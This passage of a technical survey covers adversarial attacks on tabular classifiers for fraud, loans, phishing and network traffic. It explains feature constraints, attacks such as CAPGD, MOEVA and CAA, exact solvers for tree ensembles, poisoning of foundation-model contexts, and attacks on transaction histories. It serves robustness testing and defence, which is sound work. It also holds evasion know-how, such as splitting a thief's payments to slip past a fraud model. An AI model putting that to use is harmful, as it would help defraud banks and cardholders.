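It is also hard to decide what counts as an error. Kireev and colleagues do not require that an altered record keep its true class, arguing that any feasible change within the attacker's budget is a threat. This works for card fraud, because changing the amount of a transaction does not change whether the card was stolen. It is less convincing for loans. Someone who would have defaulted on 10,000 might repay 9,000, so a model that accepts the smaller loan may be right. The Lending Club data show only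 what happened to the original loan, so they can't be used to check the model's decision on the altered one. Changes that don't affect the applicant's finances, such as a different application hour, provide clearer evidence.

### Where the rules come from

The most reliable source of constraints is the code that turns raw data into features. It shows which columns together encode one category, which features are sums or ratios of others, and how the system rounds. Technical standards can also supply constraints. Simonetto and colleagues took the immutable features for their malware data from Microsoft's description of the file format, and their rules for network traffic include the maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes.

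People such as fraud investigators and loan officers have to list which features can be changed and how hard each one is to change, because what an applicant can forge or how long a thief can wait can't be worked out from code. They may forget rules that seem too obvious to mention, and may describe what customers usually do as if it were all they could do.

The third source is the data. The simplest method uses the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training set as its bounds, as Simonetto and colleagues did for the loans. This treats values that haven't been seen yet as impossible. If the largest income in the training data is 300,000, an applicant earning 310,000 breaks the rule, and more genuine applicants will break it as incomes rise. A single typing error can also widen a bound so far that it excludes nothing.

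Published attacks differ in how many of these rules they follow. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists some attacks that handle immutable features, one that keeps each feature in a range set by a "primary" feature, and FENCE, which updates families of dependent features together. The paper describes the results as ranging from loosely to totally realistic. A report that an attack produced "feasible" records therefore means little unless it lists the rules those records satisfy.

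### Mining rules with CaFA

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, automate the search for relations with a tool from database research, the denial constraint. This is a list of conditions that cannot all be true of a pair of records. For the loans, one could be:

no two loans have the same rate and term, while the first has the smaller amount and the larger instalment

Suppose that the training data include a loan of 9,500 at 1% over 36 months, with an instalment of 315.54. The invalid record above, with an amount of 9,000 and an instalment of 332.14, breaks the rule because its amount is smaller but its instalment is larger. A record with an amount of 9,000 and an instalment of 300 would pass, although the correct instalment is 298.93. It would fail only if the data also included a loan between 9,000 and about 9,032 at the same rate and term. Mined rules of this kind can narrow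 down the instalment, but they don't recover the formula.

CaFA first mines denial constraints from the training data, allowing each to fail in up to 1% of cases so that a few bad records don't eliminate a useful rule. It keeps the constraints that rank highest for being short, well supported by the data and rarely broken. Then a version of PGD adapted to tables changes the record while respecting bounds and data types. It runs repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, to keep the number of changes small. Finally, a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical rules, adjusts up to half of the features until the record obeys all the constraints that were kept.

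Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on neural networks that detect phishing pages, predict who will buy a bank's services, and predict income from census records. CaFA produced records that fooled the model and obeyed the mined rules in 58.5%, 27.3% and 32.4% of cases, respectively. Plain PGD fooled the models every time, but only 0.3%, 4.9% and 3.5% of its records obeyed the rules. The comparison favours CaFA somewhat, because feasibility is judged by the same rules that its solver is built to satisfy.

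### Rules that are too loose or too strict

A rule set can wrongly accept impossible records or reject genuine ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors on the bank data. To measure what they call completeness, they ran the rules on genuine records held out from the mining and counted how many passed. To measure soundness, they took four rules from earlier work, altered genuine records to break them, and counted how many of the altered records the mined rules rejected.

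| Mined rules | Training records compared per rule | Genuine records that pass | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 | 500 | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the middle set because it had the highest F1 score, an average that is high only if both percentages are high. An older mining method produced 51,000 rules that passed 99.1% of genuine records but caught only 7.9% of broken ones.

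A model's measured robustness can depend on the choice of rules. CaFA succeeded against the same bank model about 78% of the time with a loose set of rules whose F1 score was 13%, but about 30% of the time with a set scoring 80%. Testing with no relation rules at all is even more misleading. On the loan data of Simonetto and colleagues, plain PGD caused a neural network to misclassify 22% of applications, and on the network traffic it caused a misclassification every time, but none of the altered records were valid in either case. Both models were still vulnerable to an attack that took the rules into account during its search, which succeeded on more than 97% of examples in each case.

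Rules that are too strict make a model look safer than it is. Under the strictest set in the table, 86% of genuine records count as impossible, so an attack could fail on nearly all of them regardless of how robust the model is. Rules that look harmless individually can still reject many genuine records when combined. If 100 independent rules each wrongly reject one genuine record in a thousand, together they reject almost 10%.

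Some of the hand-written rules also exclude records that are possible. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, and another requires administrative workers to have a secondary education. The first is false for 0.2% of the bank's own customers. A married 40-year-old student is unusual but possible, and an attacker could claim to be one. These rules describe what is plausible, which matters if a person reviews the application, but they don't belong on a list of what is possible. Some of the "broken" records that CaFA's rules missed were therefore possible.

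Before running any attack, a tester can check a rule set as follows:

1. Run each rule separately on genuine records that played no part in writing or mining it, and read the ones that fail. They point to rounding, missing values, data errors or a wrong rule.
2. Run all the rules together and report the share of genuine records that pass.
3. Break each known relation on purpose, for example by changing the loan amount but not the instalment, and confirm that the rules catch it.
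4. Repeat the first two steps on records from after the training period.

Both CaFA's data and the Lending Club data were split at random, so a good score on either doesn't show how well the rules hold up over time. If the lender introduces a 48-month term, a rule that allows only 36 and 60 months will start rejecting genuine loans. Rules about the order and timing of readings need similar checks, which are discussed with the load forecaster.

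### From the feature vector to the real payment

Even a perfect rule set describes only the numbers that reach the model, but an attacker has to change something in the world. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the numbers the feature space and the real objects, in their case Android apps, the problem space. The process that turns an object into features usually can't be reversed, because many apps may share a set of features and some sets of features belong to no app.

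For a card payment, the object is the payment together with the card's history. Suppose a card already has payments of 40 and 60 euros today, and a thief wants to spend 900. The bank computes the number and total value of the card's payments today, including the current one.

| | Amount | Payments today | Total today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment | 900 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Feature vector with only the amount edited | 300 | 3 | 1,000 |
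| First of three real payments | 300 | 3 | 400 |
| Second | 300 | 4 | 700 |
| Third | 300 | 5 | 1,000 |

The edited vector is impossible, since 40, 60 and 300 add up to 400. The thief can instead make three payments, and the model scores each one with a different count and total. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If the attacker wanted to change x by δ and the side effects are η, the model receives x + δ + η. The side effects can help or hurt the attacker. Here the lower total may help the first payment, while the higher count may get the third one blocked.

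The safest way to test is therefore to change the raw payments and run the bank's own feature code on them, instead of editing the features. This keeps the count and total correct. It also accounts for features the attacker can't see and for the system's own reactions. For example, a lender might offer a different interest rate when the requested amount changes, in which case the "valid" 9,000 loan above, still at 1%, would never reach the model.

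Pierazzi and colleagues say that a tester attacking real objects has to specify which changes are available, what the altered object must still do, whether it would look plausible to a person, and which automatic clean-up it has to survive. A thief's altered payment, for example, must still bring in money. If the bank standardises email addresses before scoring, adding a dot to the address will have no effect.

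They also prove that a real attack exists only if some change in the feature space obeys the feature rules and fools the model. The reverse doesn't hold, because features that fool the model may belong to no real object. Loose rules can therefore inflate success rates, but they are still useful. If the rules allow everything that is really possible and no allowed change fools the model, then no real attack can. This requires every allowed change to fail, and an attack that finds nothing may not have searched well enough. If the rules are too strict, even a complete search that finds nothing can't rule out a real attack.

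Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages that their model had detected and edited each page and its address by hand to match CaFA's output. For one page, this meant making the address one character longer, with one digit fewer, and adding a function that sends email. They put the function in a part of the script that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before but escaped detection. At best, they managed this for about 55% of the pages. Using the mined rules worked no better than simply changing as few features as possible, because the mining had missed subtle dependencies, such as those between the shares of different types of link on a page.

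## Testing models that score one record at a time

Once the rules are written down, the tester has to find records that obey them and still fool the model. The choice of attack depends mainly on whether the model has a useful gradient. Neural networks do, so a tester can adapt PGD to them. Tree ensembles need attacks that use the model's scores, its yes-or-no decisions or the structure of the trees.

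### CPGD: a penalty for broken rules

Plain PGD fooled the loan and botnet networks only with invalid records. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried to correct PGD's output by using a solver to look for a valid record near each one it produced. On the botnet data the solver always found one, but none of the corrected records fooled the network. On the loan data it found a valid record in only 2.4% of cases, and none of those fooled the network either.

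They therefore built the rules into the search. Their constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) maximises the model's loss minus a penalty for every broken rule:

L′(x) = L(θ, x, y) − [ penalty(x, ω₁) + penalty(x, ω₂) + … ]

Each ω is a rule in the grammar described earlier. Its penalty is zero if the record satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
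|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 | An amount of 41,000 against a limit of 40,000 gives 1,000 |
| a = b | The absolute difference | An instalment of 332.14 that should be 298.93 gives 33.21 |
| a is on a list | The distance to the nearest value on the list | A term of 40 months, with 36 and 60 allowed, gives 4 |
| Rule 1 AND rule 2 | The sum of the two penalties | |
| Rule 1 OR rule 2 | The smaller of the two penalties | |

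CPGD often fails because raising the loss can break a rule, and fixing the violation can lower the loss again. On the loans, it found valid records for 62% of applications and records that fooled the network for 22%, but records that did both for only 10%. It found no records that did both on the botnet data. The balance between the loss and the rule violations also depends on the units. An instalment error of 33.21 outweighs almost any gain in the model's loss, but the same error counts for only 0.02 if the feature is scaled so that one unit stands for 1,500.

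In their 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues suggest four further causes: CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, ignores whether the loss is improving, doesn't check the rules between steps, and starts only from the original record. The steps shrank especially fast in their comparison, where CPGD took ten steps, each a tenth as long as the one before. If the gradient is first scaled to length one, such steps together cover at most about 11% of the budget. CPGD's results there may therefore be due as much to the schedule as to the penalty.

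### CAPGD step by step

Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) keeps the penalised loss L′ and changes how the attack moves. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. Each run repeats these steps:

1. Step in the direction that most raises L′, and move the record back into the budget if necessary. Call the result z. The first step size is twice the budget.
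2. Add momentum, which carries over part of the previous move: new x = x + 0.75 · (z − x) + 0.25 · (x − previous x). Move back into the budget again if necessary.
3. Repair the record by recomputing every feature that a rule sets equal to an expression.
4. Save the record if its L′ is the highest so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′. Halve it too if the best L′ has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.

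In a run of ten steps, the first checkpoint is at step 3, the second is at step 5, and every later step is also a checkpoint. All of the first three steps must raise the loss to avoid a halving at step 3, since two out of three is only 67%.

The loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months illustrates the repair. If the network's risk score rises with the loan amount and the instalment, the gradient step lowers both.

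| | Amount | Instalment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 10,000 | 332.14 | 0 |
| After the gradient step | 9,000 | 322.14 | 23.21 |
| After the repair | 9,000 | 298.93 | 0 |

The repair helps the attacker here because it lowers the instalment further. If the network gave better scores to higher instalments, the repair would undo part of the attacker's gain. The repair comes after the step that moves the record back within the budget, so it can push the record outside again, and the final test of success has to recheck the distance.

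The full CAPGD attack left one loan model, TabNet, at 6.3% accuracy, compared with 30.4% without the repair. The repair made almost no difference on a set of phishing addresses. The rules for that set are inequalities and if-then conditions, so the repair has no values to recompute.

### MOEVA and CAA

MOEVA, also from the 2021 paper, uses no gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate records, combines and alters them at random, and lets the best survive. It tries to make three numbers small:

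- the model's score for the class the attacker wants to escape
- the distance from the original record
- the total penalty for broken rules

A candidate succeeds if the score is below the model's threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is zero.

MOEVA compares the three numbers separately instead of adding them, so it avoids CPGD's problem with units. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. For example, a candidate with a score of 0.6, a distance of 0.1 and no penalty beats one with 0.7, 0.2 and a penalty of 5. If a third candidate has 0.4, 0.3 and no penalty, neither it nor the first beats the other, so both can survive and produce offspring. The population starts as copies of the original record, because that record already obeys the rules, and only mutable features change.

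The 2024 experiments ran 100 generations with 100 offspring each, or about 10,000 scored candidates per record. That many attempts is practical for a tester but not for a thief who is penalized for each declined payment.

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records whose classification CAPGD failed to change. This saves time, because CAPGD takes seconds and MOEVA takes about a minute or more. Each attack also succeeds on some records where the other fails. In a comparison that included a third attack, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records and only MOEVA succeeded on 953.

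### The CAA study

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on phishing addresses, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. They used five network designs:

- TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weighs features according to the rest of the record.
- RLN adjusts the regularisation of each weight separately, which leaves few active connections.
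- STG learns gates that switch features off.
- VIME first learns to fill in hidden values.

The attacks targeted only records in the critical class, for example loans that should be rejected, that the model had classified correctly. Attacks that produced invalid records counted as failures. The "accuracy" in the table is therefore the share of bad loans the model catches before and after each attack, and does not measure false alarms.

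| Loan model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A tester who used only CPGD would have judged all five models robust. CAA also sharply reduced accuracy on the phishing data, to between 8.9% and 58.0%, and on the patient data, to between 5.3% and 63.8%. STG was the most robust model on all three datasets. On the loan data, this may be because its gates keep mostly features the applicant can't change. A tester could check this by blanking out the mutable features.

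The L2 budget of 0.5 is generous for amounts of money. If each feature is scaled from 0 to 1 and loans range from 1,000 to 40,000, an applicant can cut a request for 20,000 to 1,000 without using up the budget. Some of the "errors" the attack causes could therefore be sound decisions about a much smaller loan. The same budget may be too tight for categories. If each category is a column of 0 or 1, switching from one to another moves the record a distance of √2, about 1.41, so no attack within the budget can make the change. Printing a few records from successful attacks would show what was altered.

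The attacker in this study knows the model, the data and the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, defines ten scenarios in which the attacker knows less and less. There are five levels of access, from the full model down to separate data from the same distribution, and the attacker may or may not know the rules at each level. None of the scenarios matches the card thief described earlier, who sees accepted and declined payments but has no training data, because in the scenario that allows queries the attacker also has the full training set.

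### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust. On the botnet data, CAPGD lowered the accuracy of each of the five models by less than 0.1 percentage points, and all five still caught at least 95% of botnet traffic. But MOEVA, another attack, lowered TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0%.

| Botnet model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA, 100 generations | CAA, more generations |
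|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 0% at 1,000 |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | Below 40% at 200, 0% at 1,000 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | Still robust at 1,000 |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | Still robust at 1,000 |

RLN looked robust until the search ran twice as long. TabTransformer and STG may be robust within this budget, or a better search may find successful attacks on them. More CAPGD steps did not help, so it makes sense to use extra computing time on MOEVA, running it until the results stop changing.

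Testers can also check an attack by raising its budget. Every record within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a larger budget can't make a model safer. Yet when CAA's budget rose from 1 to 5, STG's accuracy on the loans rose from 38.5% to 48.9%, because the attack searched the larger space less effectively. A tester who sees this should count the successes from the smaller budget toward the larger one and repair the attack.

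*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same symptom in the basic iterative method (BIM), which is roughly PGD without the random start. On one dataset, BIM's success rate against a transformer fell from 100% to about 40% as the perturbation budget grew. The steps were too long and overshot. Cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 removed the drop.

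### TabAttackBench

A study by He and colleagues compared five white-box attacks on logistic regression and three neural networks across eleven datasets, with random noise as a control. Besides success rate, they measured how many features each attack changed, how far it moved the record, whether the altered record became an outlier, and how much the attack disturbed features that normally vary little. They did not enforce relations between features, so their success rates include records that could not exist.

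Attacks with an L-infinity budget, including PGD and BIM, succeeded most consistently. On purely numerical data, one gradient step often did as well as ten. But these attacks produced implausible records. On data about criminal defendants, every record they produced was an outlier, compared with 6% to 9% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the distance from the original record and the model's confidence together. But the Carlini–Wagner attack often failed to change the model's prediction. DeepFool, which treats the decision boundary as a straight line and steps just across it, best balanced success and plausibility.

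Most of the attacks also rarely changed categories. In the census data, 99 of the 105 columns encode categories. Against the neural networks, four of the five attacks changed at most 1% of these columns, but most of the numerical ones. The fifth, PGD, changed about half of the category columns. He and colleagues attribute this to its projection step, but its random start may be a simpler explanation. The random start adds noise to every column, and if values below 0 are then set to 0, about half of the columns that held a 0 will end up above it. These changes produce fractions of a category, like the payment that was 0.7 phone and 0.3 laptop. A high count of changed categories therefore doesn't prove that an attack can handle them.

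### Tree ensembles

TabAttackBench includes no tree ensembles. Suppose a bank adds up the scores of three small trees and blocks any payment with a total above 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount below 200 euros? | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Is the amount below 120 euros? | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Are there fewer than three payments today? | −0.3 | +0.2 |

A payment of 260 euros, the card's fourth that day, scores 1.0. The score is the same at 250 or 210 euros, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves the payment unchanged. At 199 euros the score drops to 0.1 and the bank still blocks the payment, but at 119 euros it drops to −0.7 and the payment passes.

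**Attacks that use scores.** MOEVA needs only the model's score, so it works on trees without modification. The score of an ensemble of hundreds of trees changes in many small jumps, which the search can follow. In a random forest, each tree learns from its own random sample of the data. In 2021, MOEVA succeeded against random forests on 42% of loans, 39% of malware files and 32% of phishing addresses, but on only 5% of botnet records. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested CAA without its gradient part against XGBoost, a widely used program in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The attack cut accuracy on bad loans from 67.9% to 10.3%.

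**Attacks through a surrogate.** A tester can also prepare altered records by attacking a neural network, then submit them to a tree-based model. Djilani and colleagues found that this sometimes works better than attacking the trees directly. A random forest caught 27.5% of bad loans under the direct attack but only 6.5% when the records were prepared on VIME, a neural network, so the direct attack had evidently missed many changes that would have worked. On phishing addresses the direct attack did better, so it is safest to run both and count the model as failing on a record if either succeeds.

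*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the model's decisions. It changes a record by growing amounts until the decision flips, then locates the boundary by repeated halving. If a bank declines 900 euros and accepts 100, ten halvings locate the threshold to within a euro. The attack then moves features back towards their original values one by one, keeping each move only if the decision stays flipped. The paper reports success rates above 90% on models that include tree ensembles.

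The attack is described as needing only labels, but it uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, to choose which features to change. Computing SHAP values normally requires many scores from the model, so an attacker who sees only "accepted" or "declined" would have to get the values from a surrogate model.

**Exact solvers.** An advantage of testing trees is that a solver can sometimes find the smallest change to a record that moves its score across the threshold. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver picks one final answer, or leaf, in every tree so that the total falls on the other side of the threshold, and it minimises the distance from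 the original record. It must also keep the answers consistent across trees. In the example, a payment below 120 euros is also below 200, so the solver can't combine "yes" in the second tree with "no" in the first.

The result is the smallest change that works, or a proof that none does. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that the objective can be any linear function, so a tester can minimise an attacker's costs in euros if they rise in proportion to the change. Some rules that look non-linear can also be expressed linearly. For example, the loan instalment is 0.0332 times the amount when the rate and term are fixed.

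The drawback is that solving the program can take up to an hour for one record. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves, although a solver rules out most of them without trying them. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) therefore distinguishes three outcomes: an attack exists, no attack exists, or the solver ran out of time. Only the second is evidence of robustness, and only for the budget and rules in the program. Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a faster approximate search, which can find attacks but can't rule them out.

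For a fraud model made of trees, a tester could first try adversarial records built against a neural network, then run MOEVA on the payments where those fail, and finally give the solver a random sample of the payments that neither attack broke. The sample shows how often the first two attacks missed one that works. If the solver finds an attack on 30 of 100 sampled payments, the reported robustness is far too high.

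### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables, most of them synthetic. A bank gives it several thousand labelled past payments, called the context, along with each new payment. The network infers from the context how to label the new payment, without being trained on the bank's data. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 records. They again used an L2 budget of 0.5 and attacked only the critical class. The attacker knew the model's weights and the context but could change only the new record.

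| Model | Loans: before → after CAA | Phishing | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models are far less robust than STG but about as robust as XGBoost, which a bank is more likely to use as the alternative. Their phishing results are probably too favourable, since the table uses a search of 100 generations, and accuracy more than halved when the search went from 50 to 200.

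Keeping the context secret gives only limited protection. When attackers used TabPFNv2 as a surrogate with different loans from the same source, the target caught 32.6% of bad loans, compared with 9.2% when they had the exact context. Records prepared on VIME, an entirely different network, reduced this rate to 9.9%, although VIME was trained on the full training set, which an attacker is unlikely to have.

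Djilani and colleagues also propose a defence, adversarial in-context learning, which changes the model's context but not its weights. It divides the context into five parts and attacks the records in one part while the model uses the other four as its context. The altered records replace the originals, keeping their correct labels, and the process repeats with the next part. After up to 20 rounds, the context consists largely of attacked records. Each attack starts from the clean version of a record, so the changes don't accumulate beyond the defence budget of 0.3.

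When this procedure used CAA as its attack, TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA rose from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing, while its accuracy on clean data changed little. Adversarial training of the weights achieved only 12.0% on loans and 31.2% on phishing. The best specialised networks still do better after adversarial training; TabTransformer reaches 69.9% on loans. A bank would also have to repeat the procedure as it replaces old payments in the context with new ones.

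Testing with a weak attack can make the defence look much more effective than it is. When CAPGD generated the altered records, TabPFNv2's accuracy on phishing data under CAPGD rose from 47.6% to 94.7%. Under CAA, a stronger attack, the same model scored 25.9%, compared with 25.2% without the defence.

### Noise and the context in later studies

Two studies reached different conclusions about noise because they added it in different places. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), TabPFN stayed accurate on synthetic data despite added irrelevant features or wrong labels on some context records. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) found that random noise added to the record being classified could fool TabICL almost as often as a deliberate attack.

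Nassiri and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets. For each target model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its probabilities, ran PGD against that network and submitted the altered records to the target. As a control, they replaced the computed changes with random noise of the same L-infinity budget. With a budget of 0.5 standard deviations, the attack fooled XGBoost on 64.7% of records in one dataset and noise fooled it on 26.1%, so the direction of the changes mattered. On the other dataset, the attack beat noise against TabICL by less than one percentage point. Without the control, a tester would see the attack's high success rate there and miss that ordinary measurement error could expose the same weakness. The study treated every feature as mutable and enforced no relations between features, so these figures measure the models'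 sensitivity to altered inputs rather than the success of attacks using traffic that someone could send.

An attacker can also target the context if a bank fills it with recent payments. Nassiri and colleagues marked 10 of 2,000 context records with an extreme value in a few features and labelled them harmless. Malicious records with the same mark then passed as harmless 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. A fraud that the bank missed and stored as genuine would also enter the context with a wrong label, but a thief could rarely arrange the mark used in this experiment, which was ten standard deviations from the average. Accuracy hardly changed when the attacker could only choose among real, correctly labelled records and favoured those closest to the other class.

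Some context records matter more than others. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) flipped the labels of the records that were closest, on average, to all the others. This hurt TabPFNv2 and the newer TabICLv2 substantially more than it hurt an ordinary neural network trained on the same corrupted records.

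## Testing models that read a customer's transaction history

The attacks on single records treat each payment or application separately, but banks also use models that read a customer's payments in order. Each payment has a time, an amount and a merchant category, which is a code for the type of seller, such as a pharmacy or a cash machine. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes one such model, trained on billion-scale data from one of the world's largest payment networks. The model beat the existing production model by 22% on one measure of anomaly detection. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) cites several payment companies that report using similar models in production.

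### What an attacker can do to a history

A customer can't edit a payment the bank has already recorded, but they can add new payments to the end of the history or keep a purchase out of it by using cash. Each new payment must also belong to a real category, such as pharmacy or cash machine, and can't fall between two. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, compare payment histories with text and point out that neighbouring payments may have no logical connection. An odd purchase therefore stands out less than an odd word in a sentence.

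Each payment added to the transaction history costs someone money. A loan applicant trying to raise their credit score spends their own money, but keeps what they buy. A thief spends the cardholder's money, but can lose the use of the card if a payment is declined.

### How one added payment changes later features

Some models read the list of payments itself. Others read features that the bank computes over time windows, so a single added payment affects the features of every later payment whose window includes it.

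Suppose a customer has made four payments with a card in the past three weeks, totaling 200 euros, and none today. For each new payment, the bank computes the number of payments in the past hour (including the new one), the average of the card's earlier payments in the past 30 days, and the new amount divided by that average. The customer then pays 600 euros at 15:00, 300 euros at 15:20 and 300 euros at 15:00 the next day. A tester adds a payment of 150 euros at 14:30 and recomputes all three values for each payment.

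| Payment | Payments in past hour | 30-day average | Amount ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30, 150 euros (added) | 1 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 15:00, 600 euros | 1 → 2 | 50 → 70 | 12.0 → 8.6 |
| 15:20, 300 euros | 2 → 3 | 160 → 158 | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| Next day, 300 euros | 1 → 1 | 183 → 179 | 1.6 → 1.7 |

The added payment makes the 600-euro purchase look less unusual for this card, but it also makes the card look busier. Whether the purchase is now more likely to pass depends on how the model weighs the two. The hourly count returns to normal after an hour, while the average stays slightly different for 30 days. The added payment raises the average for the 15:00 payment and lowers it for later ones, because 150 euros is more than the card's old average but less than its new one.

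Working backwards from features to payments is much harder. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) give the example of an attack that raises a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. The attacker would have to move several other payments into that window, which would change the features of those payments and of others around them. To train a more robust model, the researchers therefore alter the payment itself and update its features to match. If the attacker switches to another card, the whole history is replaced and the count goes back to 1.

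Models that read the payments directly have a similar complication. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) tested a detector that reads ten payments at a time. An added payment appears in up to ten successive inputs, so they counted it as undetected only if the detector accepted every input that contains it. A payment can therefore be accepted at the till and raise an alarm several purchases later. By then the thief may have left with the goods, so a tester should record when an alarm is raised as well as whether one is.

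### Replacing payments and appending them

Fursov and colleagues ran an early study of such attacks on four bank datasets. Two were used to predict a client's age group, one to predict whether the client would leave the bank, and one to predict default on a consumer loan. The average length of a client's history ranged from about 43 payments in one age dataset to 268 in the loan data. They trained the target model on 65% of the data and gave the attacker a surrogate trained on the other 35%. The models were two kinds of recurrent network (GRU and LSTM), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, and a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in the sequence.

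These networks turn each category into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient can't change a category directly, so the gradient attack moves the embedding in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, then picks the real category whose embedding is closest. Another attack, Sampling Fool, uses no gradient. It generates plausible payments with a language model trained on payment histories and keeps the one that fools the surrogate best. Both attacks can replace existing payments or append new ones.

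The table gives the share of predictions that the gradient attack changed when the target and surrogate models were both GRUs. The average number of changed payments is in brackets.

| Model predicts | Replacing, surrogate only | Appending, surrogate only | Replacing, white-box | Appending, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 51% (1.8) | 53% (4) | 100% (2.5) | 100% (4) |
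| Age group, second dataset | 79% (3.5) | 81% (4) | 99% (2.4) | 95% (4) |
| Client leaving | 53% (8.7) | 54% (4) | 91% (6.5) | 65% (4) |
| Loan default | 33% (8.4) | 56% (6) | 98% (8.4) | 86% (6) |

An attacker who could only append transactions did at least as well as one who could change past transactions, except in the white-box tests. Zeng and colleagues contrast such attacks, which alter a few records, with attacks on time series that make small changes to many readings.

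The paper's summary overstates these results. It gives the chance of fooling a model with about two changes as 80% or more, but without white-box access only one attack on one dataset achieved this. The figures also count every changed prediction, including changes from wrong to right. The first age model was right only 56% of the time before any attack, so many of its predictions may have been easy to flip. The main comparison also has no control with random payments.

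The attack became less predictable when the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target was an LSTM. Appending transactions changed 70% of predictions on the first age dataset but only 20% on the second.

Allowing larger added payments made little difference. On the first age dataset, Fursov and colleagues appended one payment and varied the limit on its amount from 300 to 100,000. The attack changed between 80% and 99% of predictions, with no steady trend, which suggests that the model relied mostly on the category. These rates are far above the 53% in the table, even with fewer added payments, so the attacker probably had better access to the model in this test.

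The first defence was adversarial training. After fine-tuning on about 15,000 attacked histories, the model resisted most of the attacks, but Sampling Fool still worked to some extent. The second defence was a separate network trained to tell attacked histories from real ones. It recognised appended payments with 97% to 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on replacements made by Sampling Fool was only 42% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. The result for appended payments is useful to a bank, since appending is what a customer can actually do. But the gradient attack kept inserting the same few categories, and an attacker who knew about the detector could choose less conspicuous ones. *Looking around you* (2025) still uses appending as a test, applying it to models that combine a client's history with information from other clients.

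### The attack-and-defence competition

Researchers who design both the attack and the defence may make one of them weaker than it could be. *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that gave the two jobs to different people. The organisers released a new dataset of bank clients, each with at least 300 payments, of whom 4% had defaulted on a loan. Attackers could change up to ten payments per client, at most about 3% of a client's history. Each amount had to stay within the normal range for its merchant category.

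The score was the ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random client who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the first phase, attackers had full access to a GRU model. In the second, the ten best attackers and the ten best defenders faced each other without seeing each other's models.

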